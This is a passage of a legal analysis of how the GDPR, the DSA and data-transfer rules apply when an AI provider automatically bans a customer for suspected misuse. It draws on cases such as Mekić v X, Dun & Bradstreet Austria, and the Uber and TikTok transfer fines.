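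Article 22B also bars a provider from leaving a significant decision to software if it relies even partly on a "recognised legitimate interest" to make that decision. The 2025 Act created a list of these interests, including the prevention and detection of crime, for which a company doesn't have to weigh its interests against the individual's. A provider that wants to automate bans for fraud or hacking therefore has to carry out the ordinary balancing test.

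### Who has to act under each model

The EU and Britain have similar safeguards after a ban. However, the EU prohibits automated bans unless the provider can justify the automation beforehand, whereas Britain permits them and relies mainly on the customer's right to challenge the ban. But most people don't challenge bans. Anthropic received only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in early 2026. If software had issued all those bans, about 11 million would have stood without any person reviewing them, and that alone would not have broken Britain's rules on automated decisions.

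Supporters of permitting automated decisions can reply that reviewers find far more mistakes per hour when they handle appeals than when they check every ban. A company that no longer has to argue that automation is necessary could spend the money it saves on faster appeals. The EU's exceptions can also lead to people reviewing appeals instead of every ban, since a provider that proves necessity may also wait for customers to appeal.

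A prohibition affects how the company designs its system more than the British rules do. The provider in Lyon has a legal reason to suspend an account first and let an employee decide whether to close it, because it would struggle to justify an automatic permanent ban. The British rules give it less reason to do this, as long as its appeals work. They also rely more on customers knowing their rights and having time to use them, which is a weakness when a ban cuts someone off just before a deadline.

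### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. In the proposed text, a serious decision "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" one of the three existing exceptions applies. Under the proposal, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

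The argument for the addition is that companies could hardly ever use the present contract exception if automation counted as unnecessary whenever a person could make the decision. A person could in principle make nearly any decision, including one on a small online loan. The Commission justified the change on grounds of legal certainty, and business lobbyists welcomed it.

EDRi's *Beyond Simplification* objects that the change would let a company build a service around automated decisions and then cite that design as proof that the decisions were necessary. EDRi names content moderation as one area where large companies could plausibly make this argument. It also expects human intervention to become a formality if automated decisions spread while the law stays vague about what that intervention must involve.

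The circular reasoning objection is convincing when applied to AI providers. A company that signs up millions of customers without hiring reviewers could then claim it has too many to review. The proposal's explanatory recital 38, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), does little to prevent this. It says companies with several "equally effective automated processing solutions" should choose the less intrusive one, but that comparison leaves out the human review the Lyon tester would want.

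EDRi also objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, similarly criticises the Commission for moving away from a general ban. This objection is weaker, because the proposal keeps the word "only" and the three exceptions, which makes it much narrower than the British reform. The wording could still matter in court, because the Court of Justice found a "prohibition in principle" in the present text, and companies might argue that lawmakers had deliberately replaced it.

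The EDPB and the EDPS issued a joint opinion on the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. That definition could indirectly affect Article 22, which protects only people whose data the GDPR covers.

### What the governments and Parliament have done

The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, first removed the change to Article 22 and later brought part of it back. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that the change appeared to be gone from the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. Poland's comments in the consultation document confirm the removal. Poland opposed deleting recital 38 because it wanted clearer rules on automated decisions, but it also wanted a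 restrictive reading of "necessary".

EDRi's report was soon out of date. On 17 April, the Cypriot presidency of the Council explained a second compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The compromise kept the prohibition with limited exceptions, but its recital 38 restored the looser reading of contractual necessity. The presidency wrote that it had considered the regulators' joint opinion when preparing the compromise as a whole, and that several governments had asked for the new text on Article 22. A third draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, took the same approach in its recital.

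| Text | Structure of Article 22 | Could automation be "necessary" if a person could decide? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR in force | Prohibition with exceptions | Probably not, if human review is a workable alternative |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permission under conditions | Yes, under the article itself |
| First Council compromise, February 2026 | No change to the GDPR | As in the GDPR in force |
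| Second and third compromises, April and May 2026 | Prohibition with exceptions | Yes, according to recital 38 |

The later compromises would still help providers considerably. A recital can't create an exception, but it can guide how a court interprets one, and this recital addresses the weakest point in the provider's case in Lyon. The tester could no longer win just by showing that an employee could have decided. She would have to argue that the automatic closure was unnecessary for another reason, such as that a suspension would have been enough.

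The May draft is less helpful on sensitive data. The Commission had proposed a new exception in Article 9 for sensitive data that remain incidentally in AI systems. The draft's recital 33 excludes data that companies collect "through prompts during the deployment" of a system, so the exception would not cover what customers tell a chatbot about their health. Even if it did, providers could not rely on it for automated bans unless lawmakers also changed Article 22(4).

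The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors examined an earlier version on 7 October without adopting it, and that the final text gave trade secrets more protection. White's summary of the agreed position covers personal data, AI training and cookies but does not mention Article 22. The spring drafts are good evidence of the direction the governments favoured, but the wording may have changed since.

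The European Parliament must have its own position before it can begin talks with the governments, and it had none in late October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. On 17 November, *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes to the GDPR as planned. The article reports on a study in which the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights.

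The original Article 22 therefore still applies throughout the EU in December 2026. Ireland currently represents the governments in the negotiations, and Lithuania takes over in January 2027.

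## What must a banned customer be told, and how can they contest the ban?

When the provider closed the Lyon tester's account, it cited its usage policy but didn't tell her which conversation had breached it or whether a person had reviewed her case. She can attach her client's contract to an appeal, but she has to guess what she needs to disprove. The GDPR entitles her to much of the missing information, and the DSA may oblige the provider to send her some of it without a request. The provider may withhold details that would help abusers avoid detection, but courts have been strict about the reasons given for withholding information.

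### Information in advance and on request

Article 13 of the GDPR applies when a company collects data directly from a person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, for example from a vendor that sells risk scores. Under both, a provider that makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers must tell people so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. Providers normally do this in a privacy notice. A useful notice would explain that software scores conversations for certain kinds of misuse, that a high score can close an account before anyone reviews it, and that the customer can then ask for a person to review the decision. A notice that said only "We use automated systems to keep our service safe" would hardly be enough.

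A notice written for millions of customers can't explain why one of them was banned, so the tester will need Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask a company what data it holds on them. The provider has a month to answer and can take two more months if the request is complex. She doesn't have to give a reason. Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš (2025) point out in *Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen*, an expert opinion on a Dutch appeal, that the Court of Justice accepts requests made for purposes other than checking how a company handles data. She may therefore openly use her request to prepare an appeal against the ban.

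Article 15(1)(h) entitles the tester to an explanation of an automated decision, and Article 15(3) to a copy of her personal data. The copy matters most if an employee took part in the ban. In the Uber and Ola cases, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that people can demand an explanation only of decisions that fall under Article 22, but can request a copy of their data whoever made the decision. As Irion and colleagues explain, the Court of Justice counts opinions and assessments about a person as personal data, and it has applied the right of access to log files. A misuse score and a model's summary of the tester's conversations are both such assessments. If a reviewer relied on a summary that left out the client's permission, the tester could find the omission by reading the summary.

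### A refused phone contract worth €10 a month

The leading ruling on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and claimed that anything further was a trade secret. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this wasn't enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, concluded that the agency had already complied, although the agency had told her nothing more. She then took the city to court.

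The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that a person can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach a particular result, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. Merely handing over an algorithm isn't a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It could be more appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the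 outcome.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must show the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, rather than simply withhold it. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests in the particular case. This requirement ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a business secret. Irion and colleagues argue that a judge should first check whether the information is a trade secret. To qualify, it must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and have an owner who took reasonable steps to protect it. They also report that Austria's supreme administrative court decided in August 2025 that a proper explanation need not reveal the agency's scoring formula.

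The ruling is harder to apply to a language model, which has no short list of weighted factors. The Court asked for the principles "actually applied", but the reason a model writes for labelling the tester's conversation "cyber abuse" may not match what produced the label. The provider could instead rerun the classifier on altered copies of the conversation. If adding a sentence about the client's permission lowers the score from 0.94 to 0.2, the tester knows to argue that the client gave permission.

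A malware author given the same answer would learn to lie about having permission. Nobody minds if a borrower learns that paying bills on time improves a credit score, but a misuse score becomes less useful if people can lower it without changing what they do. A provider could limit this problem by telling customers about changes that are hard to fake, such as passing its vetting for security professionals.

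### A post about a draft law

On 11 October 2023 Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, posted on X (formerly Twitter) to criticise an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. His post linked to a news article whose headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post and hid his account from search. X didn't tell him, and he found out because other users couldn't find his account.

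Mekić asked X for his data two days later. On 16 October X reviewed the restriction, concluded that it was unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. In mid-November X answered his request by referring him to parts of its privacy policy. It identified the post only in January 2024, after he had gone to court.

The Amsterdam District Court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024) ruled on the data protection claim on 4 July 2024. X argued that the restriction was not an automated decision because people had set the detection system's parameters. The judge rejected this argument because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict this particular account.

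The judge also considered the effect on Mekić serious enough for Article 22, partly because he used the account to promote himself professionally and partly because X could have reported him to the American clearing house for child abuse reports. Such a report might have led to a criminal complaint and a refusal to let him into the United States. The judge found too little evidence that X had made one, so the court counted a consequence that was only possible. The Austrian ruling of June 2026 on credit scores, by contrast, required actual effects. Under the Amsterdam court's approach, nearly any automated ban for child abuse material would be serious enough.

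The court didn't decide whether one of the Article 22 exceptions covered the restriction. It accepted that X has a responsibility to protect its platform, and it did not fault X for limiting the account while it investigated. But the judge found that X should have told Mekić when it imposed the restriction, and explained the next steps and possible consequences, so that he could object. The judge based this duty on Articles 13 and 14. Those articles mostly concern the moment when a company obtains data, so another court might not find the duty there.

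The court gave X a month to explain the decision, including the factors it had considered, and to hand over Mekić's "reputation scores" and labels. X also had to give him access to his entries in Guano, an internal log of every action taken on an account. X would owe €4,000 for each day of delay. The judge refused other requests, such as access to an alleged blacklist, because Mekić couldn't show that he was on one.

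The dispute over that disclosure lasted another 21 months. X offered Mekić some of the information in August 2024, but only if he signed a confidentiality agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. He refused, and X then asked the district court to lift or reduce the penalties, arguing that it had done everything it could. The court rejected the request in March 2025 because X could have complied but chose to provide only limited information. If X was in breach throughout, it owed about €770,000 by then, though Mekić had said he wouldn't collect the money for the time being.

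### What X could keep back

X eventually released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the unredacted notes and reviewed each redaction. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) describes the court's ruling of 14 April 2026.

| Redacted material | X's difficulty or argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Content labels, such as "not suitable for work" | Couldn't show how telling this user would help anyone evade moderation | Disclose |
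| Advertising labels | They showed a level of reliability, not the system's logic | Disclose |
| Spam filter labels | Few, and partly outdated | Disclose |
| Account security data | Mekić already knew most of it | Disclose |
| Technical data | X offered only generalities | Disclose |
| Staff names | Other people's personal data, which Mekić didn't need | Withhold |
| Exact times of automated actions | Could show bot operators how fast X reacts | Withhold, but give the day |

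Irion and colleagues, who had sided with Mekić, argued that dates and times were too ordinary to be trade secrets. The court's answer on timestamps shows that this argument isn't decisive, because information with no commercial value can still help an attacker.

Van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, told the Dutch parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak dat X (Twitter) volledige inzage moet* (2026) that the ruling applied Article 15 without reinterpreting it, and that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2025) reports a case in which a court let a company withhold a complete list of the recipients of someone's data, because the list would in effect have revealed the company's customer database.

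### Opening the tester's misuse file

Suppose the tester asks for everything the provider used to ban her. The last column of the table is a prediction, because X's moderation notes are only a rough guide to an AI provider's files.

| Part of the file | Why she needs it | What an abuser could learn | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category of violation | To know the accusation | Very little | Disclose |
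| Flagged conversations | To explain what she was doing | Which attempts the software caught | Usually disclose |
| Score | To see how strong the case looked | Whether new wording works better | Probably disclose |
| Threshold | To make sense of the score | How far to lower the score | Uncertain |
| Detection rule | To challenge the provider's reasoning | How to avoid detection | Describe in general terms |
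| Linked accounts | To show that a link is mistaken | Which connections give them away | Disclose the kind of link, not other people's identities |

The category and the conversations matter most to her, because without them she can't tell whether the provider objects to the program she wrote for the online shop or to something else. She wrote the messages herself, so disclosing them reveals little except that the software flagged them. That fact is more useful to someone who has tried the same request in 50 wordings, because they could work out which wordings the software didn't flag. The provider would have a reasonable case for giving that person less detail.

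A single score reveals little, but scores from many accounts could show an abuser which changes lower the score. Irion and colleagues consider this kind of reconstruction unlikely because detection systems are complex and change often, abusers dislike identifying themselves, and many can already test a system by watching what it blocks. These arguments are good for X's log, which records results, but weaker for a file that pairs each prompt with a precise score, since a score contains more information than a yes or no. Irion and colleagues accept that the risk grows as a person asks for more detail about how a decision was made.

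The threshold is the same for everyone, so it isn't information about the tester, and a copy of her personal data needn't include it. She could still argue that she can't interpret her score of 0.94 without it. The provider might meet that need by telling her whether her score was close to the threshold.

In a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice thought an algorithm a poor explanation because people wouldn't understand it. That reason may not apply to some of Anthropic's classifiers, which it builds by giving Claude special instructions, because people may be able to understand instructions written in plain language. A provider that wants to keep such instructions secret would therefore do better to argue that publishing them would help people evade the classifier, though it would still have to describe what the classifier looks for.

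A ban can depend more on linked accounts than on anything the customer wrote. If the provider closed her account because her payment card was also used to pay for 30 fraudulent ones, she needs to know about the card so that she can report it stolen. She doesn't need the names on the other accounts, which are other people's data, like the staff names in Mekić's file.

Dutch law also allows companies to restrict access where necessary and proportionate to prevent crime. Irion and colleagues doubt that this exception helps X much. Between October 2024 and March 2025, X took 1,506 moderation measures in the Netherlands on legal grounds and about 4.5 million under its own terms. An AI provider that suspects someone of planning an attack has a better claim to the exception, especially if an explanation would warn the suspect about a police investigation.

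The provider should record why disclosing each item it withholds would be risky, as ICTRecht advises. This is easier if the provider stores the reasons for a ban separately from the details of how it detected the conduct.

### Reasons and complaints under the DSA

The tester has to ask for her data under the GDPR, but Article 17 of the DSA requires hosting services to give reasons without being asked when they restrict someone over content that is illegal or breaks their terms. These restrictions include suspending or closing an account. The service must state what it has done, the facts it relied on, the rule the customer broke, whether it used automation and how the customer can seek redress. It must do this no later than when the restriction takes effect. The duty doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, so a provider may not owe reasons to someone running thousands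 of spam accounts.

Mekić brought a separate claim under the DSA and his contract, representing himself under the EU's small claims procedure. The Amsterdam District Court decided it on 5 July 2024. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the court found X's first two replies too vague to satisfy Article 17. The court rejected X's objection that explaining every restriction would be a disproportionate burden on such a large service. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, notes that Article 17 has no general exception for proportionality. He had raised the same concern about the burden, but considers it mostly theoretical while platforms comply so poorly. The court didn't order X to supply a statement of reasons, because Mekić had learned them during the case.

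The court awarded him $1.87, the share of his subscription fee for the days of the restriction. X had relied on a term that let it limit his paid service without giving a reason, and the court held that such a term is unfair and doesn't bind a consumer. A casual user could object to a similar term in an AI provider's contract. The tester probably couldn't, because EU law on unfair terms protects consumers and she uses the account for work.

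Article 20 adds a complaint procedure for online platforms, which are hosting services that make users' content available to the public. The platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after its decision. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Unlike the right to human intervention in Article 22(3) of the GDPR, this requirement applies even if a person made the original decision or its effect was minor.

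A customer who loses the complaint, or doesn't want to make one, can go to a certified dispute settlement body under Article 21. The platform must normally cooperate in good faith, and the customer pays little or nothing. The body should decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases, but it can't impose a binding solution.

### Which AI services does the DSA cover?

These rights depend on what the AI service does. Anthropic reports that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. It doesn't list them, but its account of enforcement in those areas mentions blocking web addresses through an outside search provider.

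Saving a customer's chat history looks like hosting, since the provider stores text that the customer supplied. A provider could answer that it stores the text only to run the chatbot. If saving chats does count as hosting, Article 17 covers a ban over a saved conversation. The complaint procedure is less likely to apply, because it covers only online platforms, which make customers' content available to the public, and a private chat is not public. A gallery where customers publish chatbots they have made looks much more like an online platform. It is unclear whether someone banned over a private chat could use the complaint procedure just because the ban also shut them out of the gallery.

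The European Commission has classed ChatGPT as large enough for the DSA's extra rules, but that alone doesn't settle whether Articles 20 and 21 apply to it. The extra rules cover very large search engines as well as very large platforms, while Articles 20 and 21 cover only platforms. OpenAI includes account suspensions in its DSA reports, which suggests it accepts that the law covers at least some of them.

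### What the tester can do in four days

The formal procedures are unlikely to help before her report is due. The provider has a month to answer her access request, and a settlement body has three. Mekić waited about nine months for his first judgments and two and a half years for the appeal ruling. Her best chance is the provider's own appeal process, in which she should ask for a human reviewer, name the client and request the flagged conversations. If that fails, she could ask a French court for urgent interim relief, but she would need to show why the case can't wait.

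She can bring a GDPR claim in the courts where she lives, even if the provider is in Dublin. She may have to bring a claim for breach of contract wherever the provider's terms specify, because she isn't acting as a consumer. She can also complain to the CNIL for free.

A banned customer who wants a regulator to investigate may do better to complain before suing. The Dutch consumer and markets regulator declined to act on Mekić's complaint about X, partly because he was already in court. Van Bruggen defended the regulator's freedom to consider a pending lawsuit when it sets priorities.

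## Which rules limit moving monitoring data across borders?

The employee who considers the Lyon tester's appeal may work in San Francisco or Singapore. The GDPR allows the tester's conversations to leave Europe, but it sets conditions for any "transfer", the term for making personal data available to a recipient outside the European Economic Area. Regulators have imposed some of the largest GDPR fines on companies that failed to meet these conditions.

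### Three ways to send data abroad

Chapter V of the GDPR, which covers transfers, applies in addition to the rules on legal grounds. A provider that can rely on legitimate interests to investigate the tester still needs a separate ground to show her file to someone abroad.

The simplest legal ground for moving personal data across borders is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) listed 15 countries and territories with such a decision, including Britain, Japan and the United States. Singapore, India and China were not among them. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

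Without an adequacy decision, companies mostly use standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms drafted by the Commission. The recipient promises to protect the data to European standards, and the people whose data is transferred can enforce many of its promises. A contract can't bind a foreign government, so the sender must also assess whether the destination's law would let the recipient keep those promises. If it would not, the sender has to add protection, such as encryption, or refrain from transferring the data.

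Article 49 contains a few exceptions, such as for transfers necessary for a contract or a legal claim. A company can also cite "compelling legitimate interests", but only if the transfer is not repetitive and concerns a limited number of people. It must also inform its supervisory authority. A provider might use this exception to send one urgent file to an outside specialist, but it could not use it to run a daily review queue.

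### Schrems II and the third American deal

The Court of Justice annulled two earlier EU–US arrangements, Safe Harbour in 2015 and the Privacy Shield in 2020, in cases that began with complaints about Facebook by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. In the 2020 judgment, *Schrems II*, the Court found that American intelligence agencies could collect Europeans' data beyond what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge this. The Court left standard contractual clauses in place, but required every sender to verify that the data would have protection "essentially equivalent" to that in the EU, and to stop the transfer if it couldn't guarantee this.

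The Data Privacy Framework replaced the Privacy Shield in July 2023. American companies join by publicly committing to its rules, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. More than 3,700 had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026). To answer the Court's concerns about surveillance, the Biden administration created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints.

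Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost on 3 September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025) sets out his four grounds. He disputes that the review court's judges are independent, and argues that the court is not a tribunal established by law because it rests on an executive order. He also argues that American agencies need no independent approval before collecting data in bulk, and that the president can secretly update the list of purposes for which they may do so. The Court of Justice had not ruled by late November 2026.

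A second threat to the framework came on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. EU treaty law requires independent oversight of data protection. In its statement *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision on the framework. The group wants the Commission to withdraw the decision, and the EDPB asked the Commission in July to review it.

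American and European officials told a conference in November that the ruling had no practical effect on the framework. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, rather than government access to data, and did not affect the other transfer tools, Duball reports.

Klingvall's distinction matters to a provider that keeps standard contractual clauses as a fallback. If the Court annulled the framework only because the FTC had lost its independence, the clauses would probably survive, since they rely on other enforcers. If it did so because of American surveillance, the clauses would be weak too, because a company using them has to assess the same surveillance law. Meta relied on such clauses after *Schrems II* and was still fined €1.2 billion in 2023.

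Latombe's case is unlikely to settle the argument about the FTC, because in an annulment action EU judges assess a decision on the law and facts as they stood when it was adopted. This decision was adopted three years before *Slaughter*. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but he had not filed it by 19 November. For now the framework is valid, and a provider whose American parent has joined may use it.

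### Opening a file from another continent

Under guidelines that the EDPB finalised in 2023, a transfer occurs when a controller or processor subject to the GDPR sends data, or otherwise makes them available, to another controller or processor outside the European Economic Area. Letting the recipient read a conversation on a screen makes it available, so a transfer can occur even if the file stays on a server in Dublin.

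For data to count as transferred, the recipient has to be a separate company or person from the sender. Suppose the tester's contract is with the provider's Irish subsidiary. If an investigator employed by the American parent opens the tester's conversations from San Francisco, the Irish company has transferred them to the parent. If an employee of the Irish company opens them on a business trip to Singapore, there is no transfer in the EDPB's view, because an employee is part of the company. The risks could be much the same, and the Irish company must still protect the data on the trip and may have to forbid such access altogether.

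Removing the tester's name before sending the file will not usually avoid Chapter V. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice accepted that data without names may not count as personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the tester's conversations contain her client's name and code she wrote, and a colleague in the same corporate group could probably look up the account.

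### Uber's two years without a safeguard

In July 2024, the AP fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to the United States. The data included locations, photographs, payment details and identity documents, and in some cases criminal and medical records. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Uber dropped the standard contractual clauses between its Dutch and American companies in August 2021 and had no replacement until it joined the Data Privacy Framework in November 2023.

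Uber argued that the GDPR already applied directly to its American company, which controlled the data jointly with the Dutch one, so the transfer rules in Chapter V were unnecessary. It also said that drivers had sent their data directly to the American company through the app, so nobody had transferred it. Failing that, it relied on the Article 49 exceptions for contracts. The AP rejected all three arguments. It held that Chapter V complements the rest of the GDPR, applied the EDPB's definition of a transfer, and considered the exceptions suitable only for incidental transfers.

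Uber's argument about the American company has some merit. When the Commission issued new standard clauses in June 2021, it said that companies could use them only where the GDPR did not already cover what the recipient did with the data. Uber could therefore argue that no official clauses fitted its case. The AP's reading of Chapter V is still better, because subjecting a Californian company to the GDPR doesn't stop American agencies from demanding its data. But the confusion over the clauses is a good argument for a smaller fine.

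DW's *Dutch watchdog fines Uber over driver data protection* (2024) quotes Uber as calling the fine "completely unjustified" and saying that its transfers had complied with the GDPR during three years of "immense uncertainty". Uber is still contesting the fine.

An AI provider could be in Uber's position if its American parent decides how to monitor European customers. The GDPR would then apply directly to the parent, and in the AP's view the provider would also need a legal ground for transferring the data.

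### TikTok's engineers in China

TikTok stored European users' data in the United States and Singapore, and staff of its parent group, ByteDance, could access it from China. On 30 April 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) decided that this access broke the rules on transfers. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes the decision as the first to enforce those rules over remote access rather than storage.

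TikTok had both standard contractual clauses and an assessment of Chinese law. According to the Data Protection Commission's summary of its decision (DPC, 2025), TikTok acknowledged in that assessment that parts of Chinese law, including the laws on counter-espionage and national intelligence, fell short of European standards. TikTok argued that the Chinese authorities could lawfully demand only data stored in China. The DPC replied that when an employee in China opens a record, a computer in China processes it. It found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how Chinese law and practice would protect the data there. TikTok therefore could not show that its safeguards worked, and the DPC did not need proof that the Chinese authorities had seen any data.

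This finding accounted for €485 million of the fine. The other €45 million was for TikTok's privacy policy, which until December 2022 didn't name China or mention that staff there could access the data. The DPC also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it had not made them lawful within six months. Shortly before the decision, TikTok admitted that some European data had been on servers in China, contrary to what it had told the investigators. The DPC opened a separate inquiry into this in July 2025.

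TikTok appealed and warned that the decision would have far-reaching effects on other companies, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok fined €530m by Irish data protection watchdog* (2025). The Irish courts allowed the transfers to continue in the meantime. RTÉ reports that the High Court thought the risk to users was limited and temporary, while a suspension would cause TikTok damage that would be nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed with the High Court in April 2026.

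On 3 June 2026 the High Court upheld the findings of both violations but set aside the order to stop. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) explains that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law. It also had not explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures, which include replacing names with codes, did not justify a milder order. The DPC must now decide again. The court accepted that the DPC could fine TikTok but left the amount for a separate judgment, delivered on 30 June, so the DPC's figure of €530 million may not be final.

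The High Court's reasoning on assessments also applies to transfers to countries other than China. TikTok argued that a company only had to satisfy itself that the data would be safe. The judge held that the company must be able to demonstrate this, and that a regulator may find a violation by identifying a gap in the company's assessment, without studying the foreign law. A provider with reviewers in Singapore may well reach a favourable conclusion about Singaporean law, but it needs a written assessment that covers misuse files and how its reviewers open them. It must also name Singapore in its privacy notice.

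Technical protection helps less with misuse review than with most other work, because an investigator has to read the conversation, whereas a backup company can store encrypted files without the key. In its 2021 recommendations on extra safeguards, the EDPB could not think of an effective technical measure for cases where the recipient needs readable data and the authorities in its country have excessive powers. If the assessment goes badly, the provider's main option is to have someone else do the review.

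### Why data stay in one region

The GDPR allows companies to move data out of Europe if they meet the conditions in Chapter V. Companies often say the GDPR obliges them to keep data in Europe, but usually they have made a business choice to store it locally so that they don't have to meet those conditions. They can reverse that choice by putting a valid transfer ground in place. Local storage also achieves little if staff abroad can open the files, as TikTok found.

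Contracts can be much stricter than the GDPR. A bank or a ministry may require an AI provider to process its data only in the EU. A provider that then sends a flagged conversation to San Francisco breaks the contract, even if it has a valid GDPR ground for the transfer. The customer can sue for breach of contract, but it can also waive the restriction. A sole trader like the tester normally gets such a promise only if she buys a product that includes it.

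Public buyers have further reasons to want local control, as a Dutch dispute over DigiD, the login for government services, shows. The American firm Kyndryl wanted to buy Solvinity, the Dutch-founded company that manages DigiD's platform. The data would have stayed where they were, but there were objections to who would control the supplier. Three citizens asked a court in The Hague to make the state end Solvinity's contract if the sale went through, because American law would then reach the company. The judge refused because a safe move to another supplier would take six to eight months. ICTRecht reports that the government then prohibited the takeover under its law on screening investments.

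Some countries outside Europe require local data storage by law. China's Cybersecurity Law requires operators of "critical information infrastructure" to store data in China, and Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, describes that category as broad and opaque. Since 2015, Russia has required companies to keep databases of its citizens' personal data on Russian servers. A customer can't waive these rules as it could a term in its contract.

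A global provider has to comply with both such statutes and Chapter V. If a fraud ring has accounts in France and in a country with strict localisation, an investigator in that country may be unable to receive the French files, and an investigator in Dublin may be unable to receive that country's files. The provider could let each investigator examine the accounts in their own region and share findings that don't identify anyone, but neither would see the whole ring.

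### When American authorities demand the file

The US CLOUD Act of 2018, by contrast, requires American communications and cloud companies to hand over data in their possession, custody or control when the authorities make a valid legal demand, wherever the data are stored. Keeping the tester's file on a server in Dublin therefore doesn't protect it from such a demand if the provider's American parent can obtain it from the Irish subsidiary.

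Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court judgment or official order to transfer personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. ICTRecht notes that the EU and the United States have no agreement covering demands made directly to companies under the CLOUD Act. An American prosecutor can instead ask the Irish authorities to obtain the data under an existing treaty, but this is slower.

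A company can sometimes disclose data directly despite Article 48, because the other transfer grounds in Chapter V remain available. Under EDPB guidance finalised in 2025, the company needs both an ordinary legal ground for disclosing the data and a ground for transferring it. The first is difficult to establish because the GDPR's "legal obligation" ground covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an American order doesn't count. The second may depend on the Article 49 exception for important reasons of public interest, and EU or member state law must recognise that interest.

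The provider may therefore have to choose which law to break. It can ask an American court to narrow or cancel the demand out of respect for European law, but the judge decides how much weight European law deserves. The CLOUD Act's special procedure for such conflicts protects only the laws of countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act, such as Britain. Deleting misuse files once it no longer needs them would help the provider more, since it can't be ordered to produce what it doesn't have.

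### The tester's file, from Dublin to Singapore

Suppose the provider's Irish company runs the classifier in Dublin, its American parent investigates serious cases, and a sister company in Singapore covers the night shift. The table gives the ground that Chapter V requires at each step. The provider also needs an ordinary legal ground throughout, which for the investigation itself is normally legitimate interests.

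| Step | Is it a transfer? | Ground under Chapter V |
|---|---|---|
| The Irish company stores and scores the conversations in Dublin | No | None needed |
| The parent's investigator opens them from San Francisco | Yes | The Data Privacy Framework, if the parent has joined for this kind of data; otherwise standard clauses and an assessment |
| The sister company's reviewer opens them from Singapore | Yes | Standard clauses and an assessment of Singaporean law |
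| An Irish employee opens them on a trip to Singapore | Probably not | None, but the company must keep the data secure |
| The Irish company releases the file for American police | Yes | An international agreement or a narrow exception |

The first row would change if the classifier ran on the parent company's servers in the United States. The provider would then send every conversation there, including the great majority that no classifier flags, and would need a legal ground for transferring all of them.

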